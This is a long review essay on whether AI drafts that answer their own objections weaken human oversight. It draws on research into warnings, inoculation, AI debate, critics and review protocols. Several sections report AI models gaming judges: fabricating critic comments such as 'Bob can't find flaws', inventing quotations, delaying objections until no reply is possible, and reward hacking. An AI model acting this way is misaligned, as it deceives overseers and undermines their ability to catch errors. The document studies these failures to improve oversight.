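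The result for the other topic resembles umbrella protection, but participants read rumour articles only on their assigned topic. The result therefore shows that disbelief spread from one set of rumours to another, not that people resisted a new attack.

The comparison group's material also did not cover whether the rumours were true. The refutations may have worked because they answered the rumours or because they contained facts about how elections work. Linegar and colleagues did not include an equivalent of a one-sided message, such as an article explaining how officials maintain voter rolls without mentioning any rumour. Their results therefore show that AI-written refutations can have lasting effects, but not that these effects last longer than those of a one-sided case.

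### Warnings about bias and risk

A warning given in advance must be written before anyone knows what the AI system will say. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested such a warning in an experiment with 2,144 Americans who held a mistaken belief about economics, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to remain truthful, had three rounds of conversation to persuade them of the view most academic economists hold. Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

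Without a warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86, a 28% reduction in ChatGPT's persuasive effect (plausible range 16% to 40%). The stronger warning also reduced the share of people who abandoned the belief completely from 34% to 22%. A general notice that AI systems can have biases, which their developers try to correct, protected people significantly less than either warning about a particular party.

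Most of the persuasive effect remained. If a draft would normally raise an overseer's confidence in paying a claim from 50% to 80%, reducing that increase by 28% would still leave their confidence at about 72%.

People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, and there was little sign that they dismissed what ChatGPT said without engaging with it. If the experiment had measured only counterarguing, the warning would have appeared to improve scrutiny. But ChatGPT was defending the expert consensus, so the extra arguments helped people keep their misconceptions. ChatGPT never argued for the mistaken view, so we cannot tell whether the warning would have been as effective, or more effective, at protecting people from errors.

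A warning about political bias also gives people a reason to defend their own side, which a warning about insurance drafts would not. Health information is closer to insurance drafts in this respect. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 500 participants saw the same five health conversations with a chatbot. Some saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The others first went through a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a faulty answer.

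The cards lowered average trust in AI systems for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale. Cards about health-specific risks lowered it more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models produce such errors made no significant difference. The cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on an AI system. Their average confidence was 3.85, compared with 3.97 for people who saw only the usual line, a difference that could be due to chance.

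Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether anybody made better decisions. Participants never had to separate good health answers from bad ones, so the experiment shows that trust fell but not whether the new level was more appropriate. In written comments, many participants concluded that they should verify important information but rarely said what they would verify or how, which suggests one obstacle to better decisions. An overseer who reads that the system makes mistakes likewise does not know what to check until somebody tells them which parts of a draft tend to be wrong.

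### Assistants that are consistently wrong

Experience with an unreliable AI could teach people the caution that a warning does not. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. The table shows how often students then adopted its answer.

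| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each conversation? | Assistant had always been right | Assistant had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure (Experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Student unsure (Experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Student confident and correct (Experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Student confident and correct (Experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

Students learned to rely less on a bad assistant only when they found out the right answers. Without that information, the assistant's accuracy made no significant difference to how much they relied on it. In the second experiment, they rated the always-wrong assistant as making somewhat more errors than the always-right one, but they followed its advice just as often.

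Both experiments used the same instructions, which warned students that the adviser might not always be correct and told them to think critically. Because every student received these instructions, the experiments can't show how much worse students would have done without them. But the general warning did not stop an assistant that had already given four wrong answers from persuading nine in ten students.

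The third experiment comes closest to varying whether the AI system answered objections. Some students had a conversation with the system, while others saw only a line stating which answer was correct. The conversations persuaded 42% of students and the bare line 17%. After feedback on four wrong answers, the figures were 21% and 6%. Jones and colleagues found no significant difference between the two formats in how much the assistant's record mattered. The conversations were also more persuasive than the bare line after a good record, and they supplied reasons and evidence, so the results don't show that a system that can answer doubts is harder to discredit.

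A colleague who questions a draft may also be less persuasive than the AI that wrote it. In the fourth experiment, students adopted AI advisers' answers 83% of the time and human advisers' answers 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants. An experienced claims handler who can point to page nine of the policy should be more persuasive than they were.

### Inoculation against inoculation

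A warning could also describe the technique itself. Researchers have inoculated people against fake news and propaganda, and, as the review *Inoculation Theory* notes, even against inoculation. In 2013, John Banas and Gregory Miller published an experiment with 312 participants on this approach, which they called "metainoculation".

One group read an inoculation message against the theory that the American government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. A second group received both the message and a warning about such messages, and a third received neither. All three groups later watched 40 minutes of *Loose Change*, a film that promotes the theory. *Assessing inoculation's effectiveness in motivating resistance to conspiracy propaganda* describes the inoculation messages in this line of research as conventional essays of about a page, so the message was much shorter than the film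 it was meant to counter.

Inoculated people resisted the film more than people who had received no message, and fact-based messages protected them better than logic-based ones. Warning people about inoculation then reduced this protection. This is the most direct evidence in this section that people can become less resistant once they know how a message is meant to work on them. It comes from one experiment with human-written messages, though. Because the group without inoculation had no one-sided message to read, Banas and Miller did not separate the effect of refuting objections from the effect of reading a case against the theory.

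The reduced protection also made people's beliefs less accurate, because the film was wrong. Metainoculation includes no check on whether the next challenge is a good one.

It would not be enough for an insurance company to remove phrases such as "some people will object" from the system's drafts, because a counterargument can create a sense of threat without any forewarning, as the 2026 review *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* also notes. The company would have to warn its staff about the answered objection itself. An equivalent of metainoculation might read:

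> The system chose the objection in this draft and wrote the reply. Reading a good reply can make you less open to other objections, even ones the draft never mentions. In earlier drafts, the system answered a point about late premiums but overlooked the definition of an empty home. If a colleague or a new document raises a problem, it helps to judge it as if you had not yet approved the claim.

The third sentence gives an example from the company's own work, because specific warnings had more effect than general ones in the studies of political bias and health information. The last sentence gives an instruction, because the health cards apparently didn't make clear what to do. The warning doesn't suggest that the system is biased or usually wrong, since that might lead staff to reject sound replies as well. Nobody has tested a warning like this on overseers, and if it appeared on every draft,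 staff might soon stop reading it, as seems to have happened with constant counter-explanations in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment.

In the earlier invented example of 100 later objections, a warning that removed all the extra resistance would lead staff to act on nine more sound objections but also to reopen 18 more files unnecessarily. The company should want such a warning if ignoring a sound objection costs it more than twice as much as reopening a file unnecessarily. This is likely for a burst pipe and less likely for a broken window.

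## Does it help if a second model raises the objections?

Objections from a second model can help a judge reject wrong answers, but apparently only if that model is better than the judge at recognising errors and the judge checks the objections. People have also judged disputed claims more accurately after two AI systems argued against each other than after one argued alone. However, training a second model to win arguments can teach it to raise false objections.

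### Debate, consultancy and open consultancy

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge. Two systems take opposing positions and argue in turns, then a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, picks a winner. The debate is zero-sum, and training reinforces whatever wins.

*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift Alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) explains why debate between two models might help. Even if the judge cannot assess an answer directly, the debaters can break their disagreement into smaller claims until they reach one the judge can assess. If lies are harder to defend than to refute, training should favour honest answers.

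In the insurance case, one system would recommend payment, and its opponent would object that the house had stood empty for 40 days. The first system would reply that a neighbour had moved in, and the opponent would quote page nine. This exchange would narrow the dispute about the whole claim to whether a neighbour counts as a relative, which the overseer could settle by reading one sentence.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer and a judge questions it before deciding. The experimenter normally assigns the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes consultancy as a stand-in for RLHF, in which a system also has to satisfy a person who may not notice its errors. In open consultancy, which Fabien Roger described in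 2024, the consultant argues for an answer it chooses.

| Format | Who chooses the answer | Who chooses the objections | Who replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy with an assigned side | Experimenter | Judge, by asking questions | Consultant |
| Open consultancy | AI system | Judge, if the format allows questions | The same system |
| Draft with a rebutted self-objection | AI system | The same system | The same system |
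| Debate | Experimenter or AI system | Opposing system | The system under attack |

A draft that answers its own objection is a form of open consultancy, though it can read like a short debate. The system chooses the recommendation, the objection and the reply, and nobody with a reason to defeat the recommendation takes part. The system can mention the empty house, answer with the neighbour's arrival and stop there. An opponent would continue to page nine, because it wins by showing that the reply is wrong.

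The overseer could take the opponent's role by asking questions. But the overseer would have to think of them, and people in Kim and colleagues' experiment had far fewer questions after reading an explanation.

### Debates with human judges

Early experiments gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In a 2023 study by Michael and others, only the debaters had read the short story in question, and judges did better after debate than after consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same kind of task with language models as debaters, and people again judged better after debate. In 2024 Zachary Kenton and others tested mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and the advantage over consultancy shrank. An overseer in the claims office can read the policy, so the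 experiments without hidden information match that situation more closely.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptical. In each session, a participant answered true or false, went through three rounds with either one GPT-4o consultant or two GPT-4o debaters, and answered again.

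Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged (61.4% before and 60.0% after). Most of the difference came from people with mainstream views, who switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancy sessions but 9% of debates. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

Assigning sides made consultancy look worse than it would be in practice. The consultant argued for the wrong answer in about half of the sessions, and a system that chose its own answers would usually be wrong less often. Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. Judges ended up with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and in 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right a share *s* of the time, then

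accuracy after consultancy = 0.84*s* + 0.37(1 − *s*)

This reaches debate's 70.1% when *s* is about 0.70. The table applies the same results to 100 insurance drafts, of which 20 are wrong.

| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts accepted (of 80) | 67.1 | 56.1 |
| Wrong drafts accepted (of 20) | 12.5 | 6.0 |
| Right decisions (of 100) | 74.6 | 70.1 |

Consultancy now produces more correct decisions, but debate halves the number of missed errors. The company would be better off with debate if a missed error cost it more than about 1.7 times as much as a wrong rejection.

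The estimate assumes that judges would treat a more reliable system the same way. It also assumes that judges can see through the system's own mistakes as easily as the wrong answers an experimenter makes it defend. That is doubtful, because an argument that misled the system might also mislead the judge. On the other hand, the judges in these debates did not know which answer GPT-4o would have given by itself. An overseer who knew which side the draft recommended might reject fewer correct drafts.

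*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of 507 people across five conditions. Each person judged one pair of statements about a little-known scientific or technological topic, such as mirror life or the history of supersonic aircraft. In the debate condition, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, one copy defended an assigned statement. This made people more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%.

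The debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, which makes the contrast with the consultancy group less clear. Someone who guesses wrongly and then guesses again will be right half of the time, so part of the rise may have nothing to do with the debates. Judging by the percentages, there were about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups of that size, the gap in final accuracy (57.6% against 48.75%) could easily be due to chance.

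Both studies favour debate, but neither compared it with a system that defends an answer it chose itself, as one that raises and rebuts its own objections does.

### An independent critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares setups with and without a critic, using language models as judges. A strong model wrote a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model, the critic, decided whether it agreed. Both copies then argued for two rounds, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the open consultancy version, the solver defended its solution for two rounds without a critic.

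The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 abstract puzzles about grid patterns. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, where a perfect score is 1. For wrong solutions, F1 combines the share the judge rejected with the share of its rejections that were right. Macro-F1 averages this with the same measure for correct solutions, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. In the table, "checked" means the judge did its own working before reaching a correct verdict.

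| Solver and critic / judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Checked without a critic | Checked with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
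| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points but remained significant.

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic cut wrong acceptances by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected correct solutions. The cut is bigger than it sounds, because it appears to be a share of all solutions, including the correct ones. A follow-up by the same researchers, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), gives the figures needed to work this out for the larger Qwen pair. The solver was right 73.7% of the time. The critic raised the judge's accuracy by 7.6 points and its balanced accuracy, which weights correct and wrong solutions equally, by 14.3. If *x* is the rise in the share of correct solutions accepted and *y* is the rise in the share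 of wrong solutions rejected, then

0.737*x* + 0.263*y* = 7.6

½(*x* + *y*) = 14.3

The answers are *x* = 0.2 and *y* = 28.4, so the missed-error rate fell by about 28 points without people rejecting more correct solutions. People became better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, whereas the contrastive explanations in earlier studies made people reject more of both.

Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the three successful pairs, the judge gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of solutions whether it saw the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening statement. The solver's replies did not undo the effect of the critic's objections, which is encouraging. But the critic also spoke in the rebuttal rounds, so the result does not show what would happen if the solver always spoke last.

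On the programming tasks, replacing the critic with a second consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

The follow-up added mathematics problems, and here the solver's defence did harm. The table shows macro-F1 for three pairs of models.

| What the judge saw | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
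| Solution only | 0.641 | 0.750 | 0.625 |
| Solution and the solver's defence | 0.535 | 0.682 | 0.541 |
| Solution and the critic's opening | 0.709 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| Full debate | 0.690 | 0.746 | 0.575 |

On the mathematics problems, all three judges did worse after reading a defence of the solution than after reading the solution alone, because the defence led them to agree with wrong solutions. The defence made much less difference on the programming tasks and puzzles. For the gpt-oss pair, full debate on the mathematics problems beat open consultancy by 6 points but did no better than showing the judge only the solution.

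Elasky and colleagues did not compare defences that raised objections with ones that gave only supporting reasons, so an answer that raises its own objections might do more or less harm than an ordinary defence.

One commenter on the follow-up complained that leaving the critic free to agree turns the format into "a scaffolded grader", without the conflict that is supposed to make debate work. That freedom is useful to an insurance company, because a critic that had to attack every draft would also object to the 80 correct ones.

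### Judges that stop checking

The two pairs that did not benefit are the clearest sign that a second model can itself lower scrutiny. The gpt-oss judge did its own working in 82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, 31% with one, and 16% when it saw only the critic's opening. Elasky and colleagues found that these judges summarised the critic's view as if it were testimony, while the successful judges checked it as a claim.

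Macro-F1 hardly changed, so verdicts did not get worse when the judges checked less. The critics in these pairs were also no better than the judges at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, so even a careful judge would have gained little from them. Reduced checking and weak critics occurred in the same two pairs, and five pairs are too few to show which mattered more.

Other judges also relied heavily on the critic. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge did well on 88% of cases when the critic was right, but on only 47% when the critic was wrong. Some of this gap exists because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But according to the follow-up, the judges were probably doing little more than "rubber stamping", although they had been told to verify the solution themselves.

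The judges in these experiments were language models, so the percentages are weak evidence about claims staff. Carro and colleagues found that even the direction of the effect can differ between humans and models. Debate helped their human judges, but most of the models they tested did not improve significantly, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that may be due to chance. The models often had the facts already, so debate had less to add.

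However, both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions make sense for human overseers. A critic that knows no more than the overseer can do little more than prompt them to look again. If the overseer passes on the critic's verdict without opening the policy, the company is relying on the critic alone. People may do this for reasons that models lack, such as tiredness or the comfort of sharing the blame.

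An overseer might also check less when a critic raises no objection. Suppose, with invented figures, that a critic objects to 14 of the 20 wrong drafts and 8 of the 80 correct ones. Of the 78 drafts without an objection, 6 are wrong, or 7.7%. Drafts with a good rebuttal had the same error rate in the earlier calculation, so under the same assumptions the overseer would be right to skip these drafts. Training the drafting system ruined the rebuttal as a signal, but a critic has no draft to defend, so training it to find errors should reduce the number it misses.

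A second model's objections help only if the two models have different weaknesses. The critics in these experiments were copies of the solver, and the judges came from the same family of models. If the drafting system misreads page nine, a copy of it may well make the same mistake.

### Answering an objection before the opponent raises it

A debater who expects an objection can raise it first and answer it. The system that recommends payment might begin by saying that its opponent will mention the empty house, but that the neighbour's arrival settles the matter. If judges respond as people did in the inoculation experiments, the objection would then persuade them less when the opponent raised it.

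In debate, an opponent can read a bad advance reply to an objection and quote evidence against it, whereas open consultancy has no opponent to do this. An opponent helps less against umbrella protection, where seeing one objection rebutted makes the judge more resistant to others. Even if the opponent raised a new objection, the judge would have just watched another one fail. No published experiment appears to have varied whether a debater answers objections in advance, but some debate research has come close to the question.

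In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The solver's instructions warned that an opponent called Bob would look for errors. In one version of the training there was no Bob, and the solver learned to write Bob's comments itself. By 30% of the way through training, it was inserting comments in the name of Bob or the judge about 90% of the time, and later almost always.

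One of these solutions was for a problem about the order in which a secretary might type nine letters. The solver assumed that she would always type letter nine first after lunch, although she might already have typed it or might receive it later. The solver wrote that "Bob can't find flaws" and gave a wrong answer, which the judge accepted.

These comments resembled self-objections but raised no objection. The solver was rewarded only for convincing the judge, and reporting that a critic had found nothing evidently helped. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The invented critic may not have been the main cause of this change, because the solver had also learned to sound authoritative and take shortcuts. When a real critic took part in the training, the solver still took shortcuts, but Kenton and colleagues did not see it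 develop the other habits.

A critic's failed objections can also make a judge less receptive to its later ones. In Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the critics had no private space to think. They often named several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, and by then the judge had become suspicious of them. Papageorgis and McGuire expected people who see objections fail to react in much the same way. Arcadia Alignment mentions the pattern as a limitation but does not measure it. Still, the pattern suggests that a draft that raises and answers three weak objections could make an overseer less willing to listen to a critic who raises a fourth.

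When debaters speak in sequence, the second speaker sees the first speaker's argument and can shape a reply to it. Carro and colleagues cite earlier evidence that this biases judges towards the second speaker. In their own debates, both sides wrote each round at the same time, seeing only the previous rounds, and the researchers presented each debate in both orders.

Simultaneous turns remove the advantage of replying last, but a debater can still guess the obvious objection and rebut it in the opening statement. The opponent can respond in the next round, so a simultaneous debate needs at least two rounds to deal with advance rebuttals. Showing the judge the statements in both orders also matters, because the judge still has to read one of them first.

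A critic with the last word can instead hold back its objection. In some of Wells and colleagues' debates, the critic spoke once after the solution and again after the solver's rebuttal. It learned to say at first that the solution appeared correct, then attack it in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues suggested simultaneous final statements as a fix but had not tested them.

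### Training through debate

Debate was originally proposed as a way to train models, with the judge's verdicts shaping what they learn. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first debate training that made judges more accurate. Kenton and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate also prevents reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting mistakes in the scoring without doing the task any better.

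The researchers trained a single model to play both solver and critic. After each exchange, the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge was not updated during training, so any weakness it had remained exploitable. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, even as the judge rewarded it more and more. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers themselves reached 77.3%, so the critic closed

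(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. Two points are a small gain, and the lack of a decline matters more. Developers who have no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they would not know when to stop training without a critic.

In early trials, the critic won almost every exchange by writing at length, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, which also left it less room to explain subtle errors. They think debaters will probably exploit the judge in ways like this unless something restrains them.

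Instructions did not keep the critic honest either. The standard prompt described the critic as an "Honest Broker" and instructed it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because it received no reward for agreeing with the solver. It behaved the same way when the prompt openly requested the strongest case against the solution. If a company trained a system to win approval, also instructing it to raise its most serious objection might have just as little effect.

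Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by preventing it from reasoning at length. Critics then invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts, although it had not helped the normal judge.

Arcadia Alignment's results on replies are also mixed. Its researchers generated many solutions, criticisms and replies for 28 problems and selected the ones that did best with the judge, to approximate training with less compute. Adding a critic reduced the solver's exploitation of the judge on programming tasks and formal proofs. Adding a reply then raised accuracy on programming tasks and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. A reply may be most useful when the judge cannot recognise a false objection unaided. If so, an inexperienced employee would need the drafting system's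 answer to a critic more than an expert would, but would also be less able to tell whether that answer was sound.

These two projects had different results on whether the critic needs training. Selecting better criticisms made no clear difference in Arcadia Alignment's experiments, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary tests that untrained critics were no better than having no critic. Selection puts less pressure on the solver than long training does, so a fixed critic may be enough for selection but not for long training.

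In a study with easier mathematics problems and a much weaker judge, Wells and colleagues found that a trained critic did more harm. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. Even so, the solver's accuracy rose during training, and with that judge it ended up higher than under consultancy. The published results come from a single training run for each format. Kenton and colleagues point out that the solver and the judge could already do most of these problems at the start, which left the critic few real errors to find.

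According to Carro and colleagues, a theoretical paper by Konstantinos Voudouris and others (2026) shows that if a judge makes systematic errors, a dishonest debater can win by steering the argument towards them. Voudouris and others suggest using several judges with different weaknesses, which Carro and colleagues tried with small groups of people. With majority voting, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and it reached 65% when confident votes counted more. Voting among copies of one language model brought no significant gain, as the theory would predict for judges that share the same errors.

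A trained critic that exploits the judge gets more correct answers rejected, whereas a trained solver that does so gets more wrong ones accepted. In the claims office, such a critic would delay payments the company owed homeowners. Staff would probably learn to ignore it, even when it quoted the definition on page nine.

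## How can review be arranged so that self-objections do not replace checking?

Self-objections are least likely to replace checking if each one gives the overseer something to check and the AI system is not the only one choosing what gets checked. Designs that withhold part of the system's case or slow readers down often reduce missed errors, but they can also make people reject more correct answers. Nobody appears to have tested these designs on drafts in which an AI system answers its own objections, so an organisation that adopts one should measure how many errors its own staff miss.

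### Judging the claim first

The overseer could reach a provisional decision before opening the draft. In Xu and colleagues' dermatology experiment, doctors relied more on the AI system when they saw its diagnosis before making their own. An overseer who has already read page nine of the policy can also compare it with the reply about the neighbour.

But answering first does not stop people from following bad advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) recruited 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone gave an answer, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. When the advice on a logic question was wrong and differed from a person's first answer, those who received it in its ordinary form switched to it 56% of the time. Many of them had little reason to defend their first answer,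 since only 36% of first answers were correct. No group saw the advice before answering, so the experiment can't show how much answering first helped.

An overseer who decides every claim unaided saves little time by having the draft. People can also cling to a first judgment even when correct advice contradicts it, as Berger and colleagues found. A quicker version would ask the overseer for one fact, such as who was living in the house in January, instead of a decision. The company would have to take that question from its own list of exclusions, because taking it from the draft would again let the system choose the question.

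### Holding back the reply

A second option is to show the objection without the system's answer. *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) proposes AI systems that act as a "provocateur", criticising a person's work instead of completing it. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *It makes you think*, tried this with 24 people who used an AI tool to draw up shortlists from a table. The tool suggested factors for ranking the items. In one version, each suggestion came with a "provocation", a criticism of at most two sentences that pointed out a risk, bias or limitation. The tool did not reply to these criticisms.

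The provocations led people to think more critically about the suggestions and their own reasoning. How people experienced the provocations depended on the urgency and importance of the task, their expertise, how responsible they felt for the result, and whether they could act on the criticism. But the findings come from what a small number of people said and did, and Drosos and colleagues did not count missed errors. They also cite research in which a risk-assessment chatbot could give users a false sense of due diligence.

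Bo and colleagues gave some participants ordinary advice and others one of three modified versions. The table covers the logic questions where the advice differed from a participant's first answer, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Version of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong | Discernment d′ | Threshold c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
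| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Argument only, with the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

The last version comes closest to holding back part of a system's case. It significantly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but the smaller fall in reliance on correct advice could be due to chance. It did worse with the jars, where people had to do the final calculation themselves. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, people relied on harmful advice 57% of the time instead of 85%, but on helpful advice 67% instead of 91%. Discernment was about the same as with ordinary advice (0.26 against 0.30), and people spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer.

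Surprisingly, the simple reminder did best on the logic questions, where it was the only version that significantly improved the balance between following right and wrong advice. That result is fragile, because Bo and colleagues did not correct for making several comparisons, and the improvement did not recur with the jars. They also expect people to start ignoring a reminder that appears every time.

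An overseer who never sees the reply may reject a correct claim that the reply would have persuaded them to accept. The company could avoid this by showing the reply later. The overseer would first see that the policy excludes homes empty for more than 30 days and that the homeowner left on 5 December. They would write down whether the exclusion applies and which page they relied on, and then read the reply about the neighbour. An overseer who has just written "must be a relative, page nine" should notice that the reply is wrong. No published experiment appears to have tested this sequence.

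### Turning objections into checks

An objection such as "the house may have been empty" leaves the overseer to work out what to do about it. The company could have the system instead tell the overseer to open page nine, copy out who must live in the home for it to count as occupied, and name the person who lived there from 5 December to 14 January. Drosos and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were better at judging the logic of an argument when an AI system phrased its explanation as a question.

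The best test of this approach compared prompts for reviewing AI plans, and the group that examined assumptions missed the fewest errors. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained one deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. The "Assumptions" group had to pick at least one step of the plan and identify the assumptions behind it, from a list or in their own words. The "WhatIf" group chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises and a fourth did neither.

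One participant said in an interview that they had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. The assumptions exercise led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the plan relied on information the task did not provide. Participants found this exercise less demanding than doing both exercises, but rated the combination as more helpful.

The experiment was too small to settle whether the assumptions exercise is better than no exercise. The groups had 45 to 60 people who each saw three flawed plans, which gives only 135 to 180 chances per group to miss an error. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, gives the assumptions group the lowest accuracy and significantly lower odds of an accurate response than the group with no exercise. But it exactly reverses the order of the four groups in the raw results and, also contrary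 to those results, makes the flawed plans look easier to judge than the sound ones. Ghosh and colleagues may have coded the outcome the wrong way round. If so, the adjusted figures strengthen the case for the exercise, but until someone checks the coding, they are poor evidence for either side.

Exercises like these also annoy people. Ghosh and colleagues describe earlier work by Zana Buçinca and others in which the prompts that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome. The usefulness of a check also depends on what gets checked. In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, freelancers who received lists of questions from GPT-4 about its own answers were no more accurate than those without lists.

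### Review as an interactive proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) proposes a rule for deciding how many checks are enough. In computer science, an interactive proof is an exchange in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The verifier does not have to trust the prover or repeat its work, because it asks questions that a prover with a false claim would probably fail. In this proposal, the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person who can make mistakes.

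The organisation first sets two limits on error:

- δ is the highest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim, whatever the AI system replies.
- γ is the highest acceptable chance of rejecting a true claim when the AI system answers honestly.

Suppose an AI system claims its conference schedule has no clashes. The organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, for example that the speaker Lee is never due in two places at once. They pick a requirement at random, ask the system for the relevant entries and compare these with the original records. One failed check is enough to reject the schedule. If at least one of the J requirements is broken, a random draw has at least a 1/J chance of picking a broken one.

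Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, which is 1 − 1/J here. Let c be the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. In practice, a false claim then passes each check with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The chance that a false claim passes n checks in a row is at most q̄ⁿ, and the organiser accepts the schedule if this bound is at most δ. If the system gives an adequate answer at least a fraction *a* of the time, a true claim passes all n checks with probability at least (*a*c)ⁿ, which must be at least 1 − γ. Extra checks let fewer false claims through, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true claim by mistake.

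The method can require too many checks to be practical. With 100 requirements, a 90% chance of performing each check correctly and a δ of 5%, q̄ is 0.991 and the organiser needs 332 passed checks. With that many checks, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is practically zero. The method works better when each check is more likely to expose an error. Zhang and colleagues give the example of checking a matrix multiplication with five random tests, each with at least a 50% chance of exposing a wrong result. Under their assumptions about human reliability, the person accepts a wrong result at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91.1% of the time. If the same person spent the same effort redoing the whole multiplication, the upper limit on the chance of accepting a wrong result would be 6.2%, because a long calculation is easier to get wrong.

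If an insurance policy has only ten conditions for payment, the overseer would do better to check each one once than to make the 32 random checks needed to reach a δ of 5%. The proposal is more useful for deciding what to exclude as evidence, because it counts a check towards acceptance only if a false claim has a known chance of failing it. An objection that the AI system picks does not qualify, since the system may pick only objections it can answer. The overseer can still follow it up, and Zhang and colleagues show how to combine such follow-ups with random checks.

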